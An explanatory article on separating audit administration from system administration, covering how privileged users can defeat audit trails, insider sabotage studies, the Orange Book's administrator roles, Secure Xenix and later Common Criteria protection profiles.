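# Separating audit administration from system administration to constrain privileged users

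## Why an administrator can defeat the audit trail

An audit trail, or audit log, is a computer system's chronological record of who took which security-relevant actions, such as logging in, changing a password, opening a sensitive file or granting new rights. According to *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US government handbook from the 1980s, its purpose is to detect and deter break-ins and to reveal misuse. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, called auditing the last line of defence because no combination of technologies can keep legitimate users from abusing their authority.

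The audit trail is a set of files and programs on a computer that somebody administers. System administration means installing, configuring, repairing and operating the system. On Unix-like systems such as Linux, administrators traditionally do this through a single account, the superuser or root, which bypasses the permission checks that apply to everyone else. Audit administration means choosing which events the system records, starting and stopping the recording, and keeping, reading and deleting the records. On an ordinary machine, the same person does both jobs. Privileged users are people or programs whose extra rights can affect how the system enforces security. When the two jobs are combined, the trail constrains ordinary users fairly well but constrains privileged users only as far as they allow it to.

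To keep system administrators from defeating the audit trail, security standards and products since the 1980s have tried giving audit administration to a separate audit administrator (some documents say "Auditor"), who has no other role. Whether that works depends on which parts of the trail the system administrator can still access.

### The life of one record

When an administrator opens a payroll file on a Linux server out of curiosity, the audit trail shows it only if the kernel, the core program that handles other programs' requests for files, already has a rule to record openings of that file. An administrator with root access can add and delete these rules with the auditctl command, and so can narrow the trail in advance by deleting the payroll rule or adding one that exempts a particular account. The rest of the recording continues and looks normal. The change is also hard to distinguish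 from routine maintenance, because few systems record everything and, under the government handbook, the auditor decides whether a trail covers specific events or all activity.

When the administrator opens the file, the kernel checks the request against its rules and generates a record with the time, the account and the file name. Root can stop all recording at this stage with `auditctl -e 0`, which temporarily disables auditing, and can enable it again with `auditctl -e 1` (*auditctl(8)*). Root can also install a modified kernel that skips certain records, which takes more skill and is much harder to notice.

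The kernel next hands the record to a background program that writes it to disk. Root can stop or replace that program. The kernel can queue only a limited number of records (64 by default, in the older version of the manual), and a failure setting determines what it does when the queue is full. Root controls both the queue size and this setting, so an administrator can make the queue overflow and lose records without raising an alarm.

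Once written to disk, the record is a line in a file, and root can change the account name in it, delete the line, or insert a false one. Reviewers search the file with a program on the same machine, and an administrator can replace that program with one that omits lines. A routine job eventually deletes old files to free space, on a schedule that root sets. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes log settings, audit reports and logging tools, as well as the records, in what an organisation must protect, according to the control text reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

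Taking these powers away from administrators is awkward because they also have legitimate uses for them. In *Cannot disable kernel's audit system via auditctl*, a 2023 message to the Linux audit mailing list, Bahr described a fleet of machines whose security-monitoring product had stopped using the kernel's audit records. The product shut down the program that collected the records but left the kernel producing them, and they flooded another system log. Bahr used Puppet, a tool that applies settings to many computers at once, to run the command that disables kernel auditing, but reported that about 0.5% of the machines kept logging. An intruder with root access could have used the same command and tool to stop audit logging across the same fleet.

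### The clandestine user

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) already showed the problem in a consultant's report for a client that wanted better security auditing on its mainframes. The client derived its audit trail from records that the machines collected for accounting, and most of the resulting reports went to its own data-processing staff. Some of those staff were programmers with direct access to the stored data, who could bypass the application that did the logging and leave nothing in its logs.

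Anderson sorted inside users into three classes by how hard it is to find them in audit records. A masquerader uses someone else's account and tends to show up as use at odd hours or in unusual volume. A legitimate user who misuses his own rights is harder to spot because there may be no extra activity, though large abuses still stand out against past behaviour. The clandestine user is the hardest to find. He "has or can seize supervisory control of the machine" and can therefore operate below the level at which the system collects audit data, or use his privileges to prevent records from being created. This definition covers both an outsider who seizes control of a machine and an administrator whose employer gave him that control.

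Anderson saw no way to detect this user unless the person also did something through an ordinary account. One could measure processor, memory and storage use from outside and look for work that no record explained, but Anderson thought this was very unlikely to catch anyone. A skilled attacker might also temporarily alter the operating system to suppress the recording, then restore it. Analysis of the audit records cannot reveal this because the activity was never recorded.

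He proposed two countermeasures. The first was to compare the operating system's code continuously with a reference copy, which would expose even a temporary change. The second was to keep independent trails for each major component of the machine, preferably on a small separate processor attached to it. He took this idea from networks, where an attacker who has to cross several computers would need to subvert every one of them to leave no record. He conceded that scattered records make more work for the people who compile and read them. But an administrator who can update the reference copy can defeat the first countermeasure, and one who also runs the separate processors can defeat the second.

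### What saboteurs did to logs

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which a current or former employee or contractor set out to sabotage an American organisation in a critical sector such as banking or telecommunications, or to harm a particular person. It left out cases whose main motive was theft or financial gain. The US Secret Service conducted the study jointly with CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

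Of these insiders, 57% had received system administrator access when hired, and another 33% had started with other privileged access. Only 43% still had authorised access when they attacked, and 59% had already left the organisation. Some got back in through an account that had never been disabled, others through a shared password or a hidden account they had created beforehand. Careful vetting of the current administrator does not stop a former one who remembers the root password, but splitting root's powers limits what they can do with it.

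Concealment was common. In 76% of the cases the insider tried to hide an identity (31%), the actions taken (12%) or both (33%), so 45% made some attempt to hide what they had done. That is not a figure for tampering with logs, since it mixes deleted and altered records with other tricks such as secret accounts and forged network addresses. Keeney and colleagues reported only that "many" insiders deleted or modified records. Their individual cases are more informative, and they match several of the steps above:

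- A temporary worker with administrator access, turned down for a permanent job and then dismissed, found the passwords unchanged, logged in, deleted accounts and cleared the security logs.
- Another insider planted malicious code in the organisation's programs, turned off security settings and erased log files.
- A third downloaded a logic bomb (destructive code set to run later) and forged a network log entry to show that his supervisor had done it. He then offered the entry as evidence against the supervisor.

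System logs nonetheless helped to identify the culprit in 70% of the cases, but that figure probably overstates how well logs hold up against a determined administrator. The researchers found their cases through press reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and 90% of the insiders faced criminal charges. A saboteur who wiped the logs well enough to remain unknown had little chance of entering the sample. The incidents also predate cloud computing, and the percentages are no guide to present rates.

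Keeney and colleagues recommended technical protection for logs and a division of duties among administrators so that some actions would need two people. Their condition was that every action, including one taken through a shared administrator account, must be traceable to an individual. In 65% of the 26 cases with relevant information, the organisation had not changed shared passwords when an employee left.

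### Dividing the power

The principles behind that advice were thirty years old by then. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on auditing. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Someone who repairs disks and installs updates does not seem to need the right to erase the record of that work. Separation of privilege, an idea they credited to R. Needham, means that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys and no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

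"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is sceptical about relying on records instead of barriers. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works as a recording device, because a thief has to damage the cabinet and the next user will see the damage. Computers rarely offer an equivalent, because breaking in usually leaves no physical mark, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and erase any internal record of tampering.

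In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duty from accounting into computer security. They argued that businesses care less about secrecy than about fraud and error, and have long guarded against both by dividing sensitive powers so that no one person can both commit an abuse and hide it. In a purchasing department, one employee places the order, another confirms that the goods arrived and a third authorises payment. None of them can complete a false purchase alone, but the defence fails if they collude. In Clark and Wilson's model, whoever certifies a program as fit to handle important data may not also run it, and every such program must write to an append-only log.

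Computer systems usually express such a division through roles. A role is a named set of permissions that a person takes on for a task. Two roles that are separate on paper may still amount to one in practice, because a person in one role may be able to gain the permissions of the other. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara can read a file. The answer depends on whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on up the chain. The same reasoning applies to a system administrator and an audit log. An administrator who cannot delete the log can still gain control of it if he can reset the audit administrator's password or assign himself the audit role. Role dominance is this ability of one role to change another role's accounts, files or rights, and so to act in its place.

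### Where to draw the line

Audit and system administration can be separated by assigning them to different roles on one machine. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, took this approach, and NIST still includes a version of it. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that privileged users who are being audited may inhibit the audit or modify its records, so only some of them should manage logging. This separation can cover every step in the life of a record, from choosing which events to log to finally deleting the record. Its weakness is that both roles depend on the same trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The system administrator repairs and updates that software, and anyone who can replace the kernel can replace the part of it that keeps the roles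 apart.

An organization can also separate audit administration from system administration by using different machines, or separately administered accounts at a cloud provider. The server sends each record, as soon as it exists, to a system where the server's administrator has no rights. This transfers log custody, meaning the ability to hold and delete stored records. Records are protected only once they arrive, after which even replacing the server's kernel does not affect them. The server's administrator still controls which records the server selects and generates, and can stop sending them or send false ones.

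A firm can have an outside organisation keep its audit records. Within a single firm, a manager may have authority over both administrators and can tell them to cooperate, or can give both jobs to one person when staff are short. An outside custodian is harder to instruct. However, the firm has to let outsiders hold a detailed account of its operations, and its own administrator still controls the machine where the records are created.

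Wherever the line falls, a control may prevent changes to the trail or only record that they happened. Open Security Architecture lists NIST's options for protecting audit information. One is write-once hardware, which prevents anyone from overwriting a record. Another is cryptographic protection, which can expose an altered record to anyone who checks but does not stop an administrator from switching the recording off. One Linux setting combines prevention and detection. Passing 2 to the auditctl option described earlier locks the audit configuration, and the kernel then refuses changes, even from root, until the machine restarts. Root can still edit the start-up files and restart the machine. The restart makes the change conspicuous, which helps if a trace of it reaches someone other than the administrator and that person asks about it.

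## The Orange Book's administrator roles and the systems built to them

The Orange Book is the usual name for the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which the US government first published in August 1983. The Defense Department adopted it as a standard in December 1985 and used it to grade how far computer systems could be trusted with classified information. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), published handbooks explaining individual requirements. *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989) covers the requirements that concern administrators. "Trusted facility management" is the standard's term for the roles, functions and procedures by which staff configure and run a secure system.

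### What each class requires

The standard sorts systems into classes, from C1 through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, the most demanding. Systems need an audit trail from C2 upwards, but the rules on administrators begin only at B2. A system could therefore pass at C2 or B1 even if a single superuser had complete control of its audit trail. Gligor thought the owners of such systems should seriously consider separating roles anyway.

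The Orange Book's rule at B2 is "The TCB shall support separate Operator and Administrator functions," where TCB means the trusted computing base. The Operator starts and stops the machine, mounts disks and tapes, makes backups and handles printed output. The Administrator defines users and their rights, sets the machine's security options, and installs and maintains the trusted software. The Administrator also does all the auditing, including choosing which events to record, managing the audit trail and writing reports on it. So B2 keeps Operators from running the audit trail, but leaves the Administrator in charge of both the audit and the system. The separation restricts only Operators, because an Administrator can always log in as an Operator and do an Operator's work.

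At B3, developers must identify the functions that belong to a Security Administrator. Staff may perform them only "after taking a distinct auditable action to assume the Security Administrator role", and may do other work in that role only if it is essential to the role. For example, someone who has been preparing bills has to switch roles explicitly before changing a user's clearance. The system can record the switch, so a reviewer can see who assumed the role and when. B3 also requires the system to record what security staff do, whereas B2 requires only that it be able to record what administrators do.

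B3 still allows one person to do auditing and all the other powerful jobs. Gligor classed auditing as a security-relevant function, along with setting users' rights and maintaining the trusted software. The B3 rule separates these functions, as a group, from harmless work such as billing. Class A1 adds stricter control over how the vendor manages and delivers the software but does not divide the roles further.

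These rules look weak as a defence against a dishonest administrator, but Gligor explained the B2 rule chiefly as a way to limit the damage from untrusted or faulty code. Any program that runs with an administrator's privileges can change the data the TCB uses to make decisions. For example, if an administrator runs a game with hidden malicious functions, those functions gain administrative power. One solution is for administrators to use a second, ordinary account for ordinary work and to run only vetted programs from the privileged one. Gligor listed defence against malicious administrators last among the benefits and claimed only "some protection" against them.

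Separate privileged accounts protect a system against bad code even if one honest person holds all of them, but they protect it against a dishonest person only if different people hold them. Gligor left each installation's management to assign people to roles. Military sites relied mainly on vetting to establish that staff were honest, and administrators needed clearance for the most highly classified data on the machine. Gligor exempted administrative functions from one kind of analysis for information leaks, partly because the people using them had already passed screening.

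### Six roles

Gligor recommended dividing the work much further than the standard required. He argued that different jobs need different skills, and that an all-powerful administrator's privileges should be spread over roles that need different degrees of trust. He also wanted to avoid entrusting all security functions to one role or person. His guide describes six roles in detail.

| Role | Main work | Databases |
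|---|---|---|
| Security Administrator | Defines users, passwords, groups and security levels; sets the login rules; responds to alarms | Security profiles of users and system; map of security labels; file-system hierarchy; system configuration |
| Secure Operator | Starts and stops the machine; sets its clocks; loads labelled disks and tapes; backs up system databases | Backup copies of system databases, with no right to alter their contents |
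| Account Administrator | Runs billing and collects usage statistics; may enable and disable accounts at users' request | Accounting files |
| Auditor | Chooses which events the system records; manages and analyses the logs | Audit logs; lists of recordable and selected events; processed audit files; audit reports |
| Operator | Backs up users' files; measures performance; adjusts quotas | Private files of measurements |
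| System Programmer | Installs, configures, patches and repairs the TCB; recovers it after crashes | All TCB files, including the Auditor's, and all TCB tables |

A person who has no command for deleting audit records can still delete them if the file system lets them write to the log. Gligor therefore wanted designers to list, for each role, both the programs it may run and the files those programs may read or change. An Operator, for instance, may need to read the system's security profile but has no reason to write to it.

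Gligor's scheme also departs from the practice Anderson found in 1980, when his client derived its audit trail from accounting records. It separates the Account Administrator from the Auditor and gives billing and auditing their own files and staff. The person who turns accounting on and off has no control over what the audit trail contains.

Besides reading logs, the Auditor can switch recording on or off for a particular user, process, security level or object (such as a file). Some events must be recorded whenever auditing is on, because later records make no sense without them. For example, if a system identifies files by their path from the user's current directory and the trail omits a change of directory, a later record that the user opened "payroll" might refer to any of several files. For similar reasons, Gligor listed logins and the creation and ending of processes as events that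 auditors should always record.

The Auditor also sets the size of the log and how full it can get before the system issues a warning. If the log fills, the system may halt further activity until the Auditor makes room. This prevents users from filling the log so that their later actions go unrecorded, but it also means the system can stay halted while the Auditor is away.

Systems at these classes attach a security label to each file and refuse access to anyone without the matching clearance, even if the file's owner would allow it. Gligor suggested creating a level above all those the organisation used for its data, placing the audit files there and authorising only the Auditor for it. An administrator who changed the ordinary permissions on the log would then still have to pass the label check.

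### The case for a separate Auditor

Gligor argued for keeping the Auditor separate from the Security Administrator, who can change a user's clearance, take over a file or create an account. A dishonest Security Administrator could misuse any of these powers, and the audit trail is supposed to reveal the misuse. If the same person can also use the Auditor's functions, that person can erase the evidence. This makes what Gligor called a "single, unaccountable individual or role" responsible for security as a whole. The argument applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of least privilege and separation of privilege to these two roles.

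He then conceded that the standard does not require this separation, although he called the alternative "obviously undesirable". He could not add the requirement himself. The handbook's preface says that "should" marks a recommendation and that evaluators may judge a system only against the standard. A vendor could therefore earn even an A1 rating for a system in which one role could both grant rights and delete the record of granting them.

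Gligor pointed out that the standard's audit requirements mention system administrators, operators and system security officers separately. But those passages concern whose actions the audit trail covers, and they place no limits on who may control it.

### Role dominance

Roles with separate commands and files can still be subject to role dominance, in which one role can change another's files or accounts and so act in its place. The changes Gligor listed are to a file's access permissions, size, security level or owner, and to an account's identifiers, password, group memberships or permitted hours of use.

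Gligor used dominance to measure both how much an organisation has to trust a role's holder and how much damage would follow if an intruder took over the role. Both increase with the number of roles it dominates. In his scheme, the System Programmer dominates everyone. The Security Administrator dominates the Secure Operator, the Account Administrator and ordinary users, who do not dominate one another. Two people who hold the same role do not dominate each other either, because each has a personal account and password. If they shared a password, either could act in the other's name, and the audit trail would not show which of them had acted. The Auditor is meant to be outside this hierarchy and strictly separated from every other role, because the audit files record what all users do, including administrators.

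The guide's description of the Security Administrator makes that separation doubtful. This administrator creates accounts, issues initial passwords, changes passwords and assigns users to groups. Gligor wrote that the Security Administrator reads and writes the password file. If the Auditor's account is in that file, a Security Administrator can give it a new password, log in as the Auditor and delete records. The Security Administrator would then dominate the Auditor by Gligor's definition.

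Designers can close this gap by preventing the Security Administrator from changing the Auditor's account. Gligor mentioned groups that the Security Administrator cannot modify, but only as an example of a mechanism a design might need. His glossary is also tentative, giving the Security Administrator authority to enforce safeguards on everyone else "with the possible exception of the Auditor". Without such a mechanism, the best remaining protection is that the takeover can be detected. The system records the password change, and even if the intruder deletes that record, the real Auditor can no longer log in with the old password and has reason to ask why.

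Evaluators could not settle such questions mathematically. For class A1, the highest, the standard requires a formal model of the security policy and an argument that the design matches it. Gligor noted that nobody had yet produced a generally acceptable formal model of administrative roles, so this requirement did not directly apply to those roles. Even in A1 systems, evaluators had to check the separation of administrators through testing, documentation and careful reading of the design.

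### The System Programmer

The System Programmer installs the TCB and so decides what every other role's programs do. The role's databases include the audit files, but a System Programmer can hide an account's future actions without editing those files, by patching the recording code to omit them.

Some of the System Programmer's work also leaves no record in normal conditions. Part of it is loading the system, which happens before the Auditor's programs and databases exist on the machine, and part is repairing the auditing programs themselves. Gligor acknowledged that an error, omission or malicious act by a System Programmer might go undetected and affect the security of the whole system. He wrote that the system must audit all use of administrative functions except by System Programmers in maintenance mode.

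Gligor's main remedy is maintenance mode. The organisation takes the system out of normal service, the System Programmer does the work under supervision, and the role is unavailable once the system returns to service. Gligor concluded that a system run this way has no all-powerful role in ordinary operation. That is true of the roles themselves, but the software that the System Programmer installed keeps running. A programmer who plants a flaw in the recording code during maintenance can benefit from it later without special rights.

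He also recommended that programmers work on a separate development machine whenever possible, or on a machine from which staff have removed the users' data. This protects classified files from the programmer but does much less to protect the audit trail, because the finished code eventually goes onto the production machine.

Gligor suggested that some sites use several System Programmers who check each other's actions, along with some form of auditing away from the machine. The login procedure can enforce part of this by refusing to admit one System Programmer unless another is logging in too. The NSA turned to a two-person rule for its administrators after 2013. Such a rule ensures that a second qualified person is present, but that person may not read the patch, and two programmers who agree to cheat have the same power that one had before.

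The Security Administrator, who has less privilege than the System Programmer, provides a weaker check. The Security Administrator supervises maintenance, verifies that the TCB is installed properly and looks for privileged programs that do not belong to it. These checks would catch a careless installation or an extra program left behind, but a skilled System Programmer could defeat them because that role also maintains the checking programs.

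A site's exposure to this risk depended on what its programmers were allowed to do. At some sites they could examine, change and rebuild the TCB, often to add support for a new device. At others they could only install a version the manufacturer had already compiled, which left the power to alter it with the manufacturer's programmers. Gligor wanted strict records of every change wherever local staff could rebuild the software. He also warned that any modification might invalidate the system's rating, which gave management a reason to limit the programmers' role even if it trusted them.

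### Who records the Auditor

Gligor required the system to audit the use of the Auditor's commands, and at B3 and above he required the Auditor to issue them through a trusted path. A trusted path is a direct connection between a person at a terminal and the TCB. Other software cannot imitate this connection, so it ensures that the commands come from the person logged in as the Auditor.

The resulting records go into the audit log, which the Auditor controls. The Auditor can create and destroy logs and empty full ones, and the role's programs may "set up, access and modify" the files. Elsewhere in the guide, Gligor described the log as private to the Auditor role and shared among everyone who holds that role. An Auditor who turned off recording for a friend could later destroy the file that contained the evidence. No other role in Gligor's scheme holds a protected record of the Auditor's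 own actions.

In *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, Gligor (1992) described the harm that misuse of audit authority can do, including inconsistent logs, lost logs, loss of users' privacy and denial of service. He wanted manufacturers to warn administrators about each of these in their product manuals and advise them on reducing the risk. But he accepted that even a detailed and accurate manual cannot counter deliberate misuse.

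The design is easier to defend because an Auditor who can delete records cannot change clearances, create accounts or replace software, and so lacks most of the means of committing abuses that would need hiding. This is Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. An Auditor can still leak sensitive information about colleagues' behaviour, or take payment to hide abuses by someone in another role. Separation of duty does not prevent the leak, because the Auditor needs no accomplice.

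The Secure Operator may incidentally provide some protection against an Auditor who deletes records. Gligor allowed either role to back up the audit files. If the Secure Operator makes the backups and keeps the tapes where the Auditor cannot get them, the Auditor cannot remove a record from every copy. The Secure Operator should have no right to alter the files while copying them. But the Secure Operator also sets the system's clocks, and can use them to make a record show the wrong time for an action without touching the log.

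### LINUS IV

Gligor wrote about ideas that others had already tried on real machines. One early attempt was LINUS IV, an experimental version of Unix that Steven Kramer described at a security conference in 1984. It is unrelated to Linux, which came several years later. Kramer built the prototype on the University of California's version of Unix for VAX-11 minicomputers.

LINUS IV divided the superuser's duties among three special users: a Security Officer, an Operator and an Administrator. In *Semi-secure UNIX variant*, Nagle (1985) circulated passages from Kramer's paper to other Unix programmers. Kramer acknowledges in them that each special user could still subvert the system, though "not without a good chance of recognition by the remaining special users".

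Kramer's aim was more modest than Gligor's. He relied on each of the three to notice misuse by the others, and did not claim that the division made any of them harmless. Such a system deters a person who fears exposure, but does little against one who can do the damage quickly and does not mind being found out afterwards. None of the three was an auditor by title, so each had to watch the others alongside other duties.

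A program called INTEGRITY compared each file's owner, group and permissions with an entry in a central database, both when the system started and at intervals while it ran. If an administrator made the password file writable by everyone, the program could report the change. This resembles Anderson's proposal to check an operating system continuously against a reference copy, but it covers less, because it would miss a change to a file's contents that left the owner and permissions alone. Like Anderson's check, it also fails against anyone who can update the reference data.

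Kramer wanted only the system's staff and its abusers to notice LINUS IV, and he wanted it to alert the staff to the abusers. By January 1985, when Nagle wrote, he had moved to a company that had no part in the work.

### Secure Xenix

Secure Xenix came much closer to being a product. Xenix was a version of Unix for small computers, and IBM wanted a secure form of it for the PC/AT, a mid-1980s desktop computer. Luckenbaugh (2025), the system's lead developer, writes in *Government-Issue UNIX?* that IBM worked on it from January 1984 until 1989. Virgil Gligor, then at the University of Maryland, had been Luckenbaugh's thesis adviser and was a consultant to IBM. He was helping to design a system with administrative roles a few years before he wrote the government's guide to them.

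*Design and Implementation of Secure Xenix* (Gligor, Chandersekaran and colleagues, 1987) describes Secure Xenix as an experimental system that removed the security deficiencies of Unix and strengthened its policies. The paper's index terms include an auditor, security levels, access control lists (which name the individual people who may use a file), a trusted path and a secure attention key, which a user presses to reach the real system rather than a program imitating it.

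To make the auditor a separate role in practice, a Unix system has to limit the power of root. Before allowing most sensitive operations, the traditional Unix kernel checks only whether the program is running as the superuser. A program that needs one special right, such as reading the audit log, therefore gets every other right as well, so an auditor who works as root can also reset passwords and replace the kernel.

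In the same year, nearly the same group presented a conference paper called "Unix Without the Superuser". Gligor's 1989 guide cites it as a source for one way of dividing the superuser's power, which he called per-process privilege vectors. Each running program carries a list of the privileged requests it may make, and the kernel checks that list, not whether the program runs as root. A designer can then give the log-reading program only the right to open audit files, and let the Auditor but not the Security Administrator run it. The privileges belong to the program, not the person, so an Auditor can use them only for what the program supports.

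It is uncertain how much of this the early versions of Secure Xenix did. Luckenbaugh remembered that the team added fine-grained privileges only near the end of the project, and perhaps only in a variant for workstations that handled intelligence material. He said they took the idea from a model implementation at MITRE, a government-funded research organisation. His memory is hard to reconcile with the title of the 1987 paper and with Gligor's citation of it, especially since Luckenbaugh co-wrote the paper.

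Both could be right. A system can separate roles by giving each one a restricted command program that accepts only that role's commands, a method that Gligor's guide also mentions, while the programs underneath still run with broad powers. This would remove the superuser account that people log in to but keep something like it inside the software. But Luckenbaugh was recalling events from more than 35 years earlier, so a citation from 1989 probably deserves more weight on what the team had designed by 1987.

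Gligor's guide is also the best indication of what he thought an auditor on such a system should be able to do: select events, create and destroy logs, and analyse and report on them. He presented the guide's examples as illustrations from the published literature, not as a description of any one product, so the Secure Xenix auditor's powers may have differed in detail.

### A small market

In 1989 IBM handed the project over to Trusted Information Systems, a security company that Steve Walker had founded after leaving the Defense Department. The company developed it as Trusted Xenix, aimed it at class B2, and sold a fair number of copies, but not a great many. None of the people who later recalled the project said how many machines ran it.

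At least one customer seems to have used Secure Xenix for sensitive work. In *What happened with XENIX?*, Natalie (2020) recalled a contract with IBM to add a second network connection to the system. He believed the customer was using it as a "downgrade" station, which moved data from one secure network to another. Downgrading lowers the classification of information so that more people may see it. A single improper decision can release a secret, so a reliable record of who approved each transfer is valuable.

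Other groups built secure versions of Unix around the same time. Douglas McIlroy, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, remembered working on one called IX in 1987 and 1988 while another Bell laboratory made a version for the government to meet the Orange Book. Luckenbaugh, replying to him, recalled that IBM later licensed a security product from SecureWare and had it adapted to AIX, IBM's own Unix. His group then took the result through Defense Intelligence Agency certification. IBM thus continued to sell secure systems to the government after it gave up Secure Xenix.

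A 1991 report from the National Academies found that slow growth in the market for secure systems made commercial vendors doubt they could profit from it, and that development was expensive. Unix had spread into business partly because of convenient features, such as logging in to one machine from another, that made it harder to secure. According to the report, efforts to strengthen Unix security would not fully succeed because "many customers still choose freedom over safety". Dividing the superuser's powers is a clear example of that choice, because it adds staff, passwords and handovers but brings no visible benefit in an ordinary week.

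Evaluation added to the expense. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the process as slow and costly for commercial vendors, and attributes the difficulty to the standard's heavy emphasis on high assurance and mandatory controls. Under Gligor's reading of the rules, a later change to the trusted software could put the rating in doubt, so vendors could not freely improve a product after its evaluation, at a time when desktop computers were changing quickly.

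Vendors also tried to standardize how root's powers were divided, so that software written for one secure Unix would run on another. Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer in the same discussion as Luckenbaugh, recalled that this effort, called Posix.1e, reached its seventeenth draft before its members gave up. He blamed a lack of demand, giving the example of ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. Under the draft standard, ping could run with one networking privilege instead of the root powers it traditionally needs. This is safer, but no customer would switch to another company's Unix for it, so companies saw little point in paying engineers to attend the meetings and rewrite their software.

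Linux adopted a version of the last draft, and Ts'o criticised the result. One of its privileges, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that he considered it almost as good as root. A role with this privilege might look limited on an organisation chart but still dominate the others, in Gligor's terms. This practical difficulty is not apparent from the six roles of 1989, which depend on somebody having already divided the system's operations into sensible groups.

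The idea survived in some specialised products. Silicon Graphics sold a secure version of IRIX, its own Unix. The system's manual, *Planning Your Trusted IRIX/CMW System*, describes an auditor account with its own privileges beside the root account. Customers could choose a mode with no superuser, in which only individual privileges counted, or an "augmented superuser" mode, which worked much like traditional Unix. According to the manual, the augmented mode makes administration simple and flexible, but an administrator or system programmer can relatively easily cause a security failure by mistake.

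By the time the government's evaluation programme issued the fourth version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it was no longer starting Orange Book evaluations, although a few were still in progress.

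## The audit administrator in later security standards

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, replaced the Orange Book. The United States, Canada and several European countries developed it in the 1990s by merging their own criteria. Each Orange Book class had a fixed set of rules, so a vendor that wanted a B3 rating had to meet the B3 rule on administrators. Under the Common Criteria, the rules usually come from a protection profile, a set of requirements that a government or a group of buyers writes for one type of product, such as firewalls. Whether a product needs a separate audit administrator therefore depends on the threats the profile's writers expected it to face.

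NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Multi-User Operating Systems* (1993), one forerunner of these profiles, came from a working group with many members from private companies. The group started with C2, an undemanding Orange Book class that had no rule about administrators, and added requirements from commercial practice. It hoped that other countries would accept the result.

### How the Common Criteria express a role

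Part 2 of the Common Criteria (2022) is a catalogue of security functions from which profile writers choose. Many entries contain blanks, which the writers fill in or leave for the vendor. A vendor's completed version for its own product is called a security target. Requirements whose codes begin with FMT concern security management, and three groups of them matter for auditing.

The basic version of FMT_SMR requires a product to maintain certain roles and associate users with them, but leaves the list of roles blank. A stricter version, FMT_SMR.2, adds a blank for conditions on the roles. A profile writer can use this blank to forbid one person from holding two roles, as a US profile for certificate authorities does. FMT_SMR.3 makes users explicitly request a role before they can use it, much as the Orange Book did at B3.

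FMT_MOF restricts who may switch a security function on or off or change how it behaves. FMT_MTD restricts who may read, change or delete the data that the security functions depend on, such as passwords and audit records. Writers can use each requirement several times in one profile, naming a different role each time.

A profile that includes an audit administrator must therefore define the role under FMT_SMR, use FMT_MOF to let only that role choose which events are recorded, and use FMT_MTD to let only that role delete records. It also needs an FMT_MTD entry that stops the system administrator from changing the audit administrator's password. The catalogue supplies the wording for these requirements but does not require anyone to use it, and a profile that omits one of them can still look complete.

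### Operating systems at medium robustness

The US government's protection profiles of the 2000s used three levels of robustness, meaning how well a product can protect itself and its data. The *US Government Protection Profile for Single-Level Operating Systems in Medium Robustness Environments* (2007), from the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, explains how to choose a level. A buyer compares the value of the most valuable data on the system with the authorisation of the least trusted person who might reach it. A closed system holding Top Secret files needs only basic robustness if every user has clearance for everything on it, because none of those users is likely to attack it.

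Medium robustness was for systems with a wider gap between the sensitivity of the data and the clearances of the users. According to the *Validation Report* on an early profile for multilevel systems, which hold data at several classification levels, suitable uses included Secret data on a system with uncleared users and Top Secret data on a system where every user had at least a Secret clearance.

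This method treats a person's authorisation as a measure of trustworthiness. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose clearances follow an investigation. But an administrator has the widest authorisation on the system, and so counts as the least likely attacker. Gligor argued for a separate Auditor from the opposite assumption, that people with great authority may misuse it.

The role requirements are consistent with the profiles' view. *Protection Profile For Multilevel Operating Systems In Environments Requiring Medium Robustness* (2001) names two compulsory roles:

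- The cryptographic administrator sets up and manages encryption.
- The authorized administrator does everything else, including choosing which events to audit and deleting audit records.

An audit administrator appears in the role requirement only as an example, in a note that a product "may provide multiple administrator roles". The profile uses the basic version of FMT_SMR, so any extra role's powers could overlap with those of the existing roles.

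The single-level profile of 2007 and its companion, *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Multilevel Operating Systems in Medium Robustness Environments* (2007), kept the same two required roles but tightened the rule on extra ones. Roles could not overlap in what they allowed, and a vendor could create a new role only by taking functions away from an existing one. In an example given in a note, a vendor that wanted an audit administrator had to rewrite every audit requirement in the profile to name that role instead of the authorized administrator. This prevented a vendor from advertising an auditor while leaving the same powers with the system administrator.

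The audit administrator role was still optional. A US ruling of June 2001 made application notes in protection profiles "informative only", and the *Validation Report* on a firewall profile lists the ruling among the interpretations relevant to that evaluation. As under the Orange Book, a vendor could comply while giving one administrator complete control of the audit trail.

### What the optional role could do

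If a vendor created the role, only the audit administrator could turn auditing on and off, select events, search the records and delete them. The administrator could delete the whole log, but the 2007 single-level profile also required the system to prevent anyone from modifying audit records, which root can do on an ordinary Linux machine.

An authorized administrator could still take over the audit administrator's role. Both 2007 profiles let authorized administrators change other users' passwords and security attributes, so one could reset the audit administrator's password. In the multilevel profile those attributes include roles, so he could also assign himself the audit role. The rule against overlap does not prevent this, because it covers only what each role may do and not the power to change who holds it. A vendor could move control of the audit administrator's account elsewhere,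 but the note on creating the role mentions only the audit requirements. The separation had the same gap as Gligor's 1989 design.

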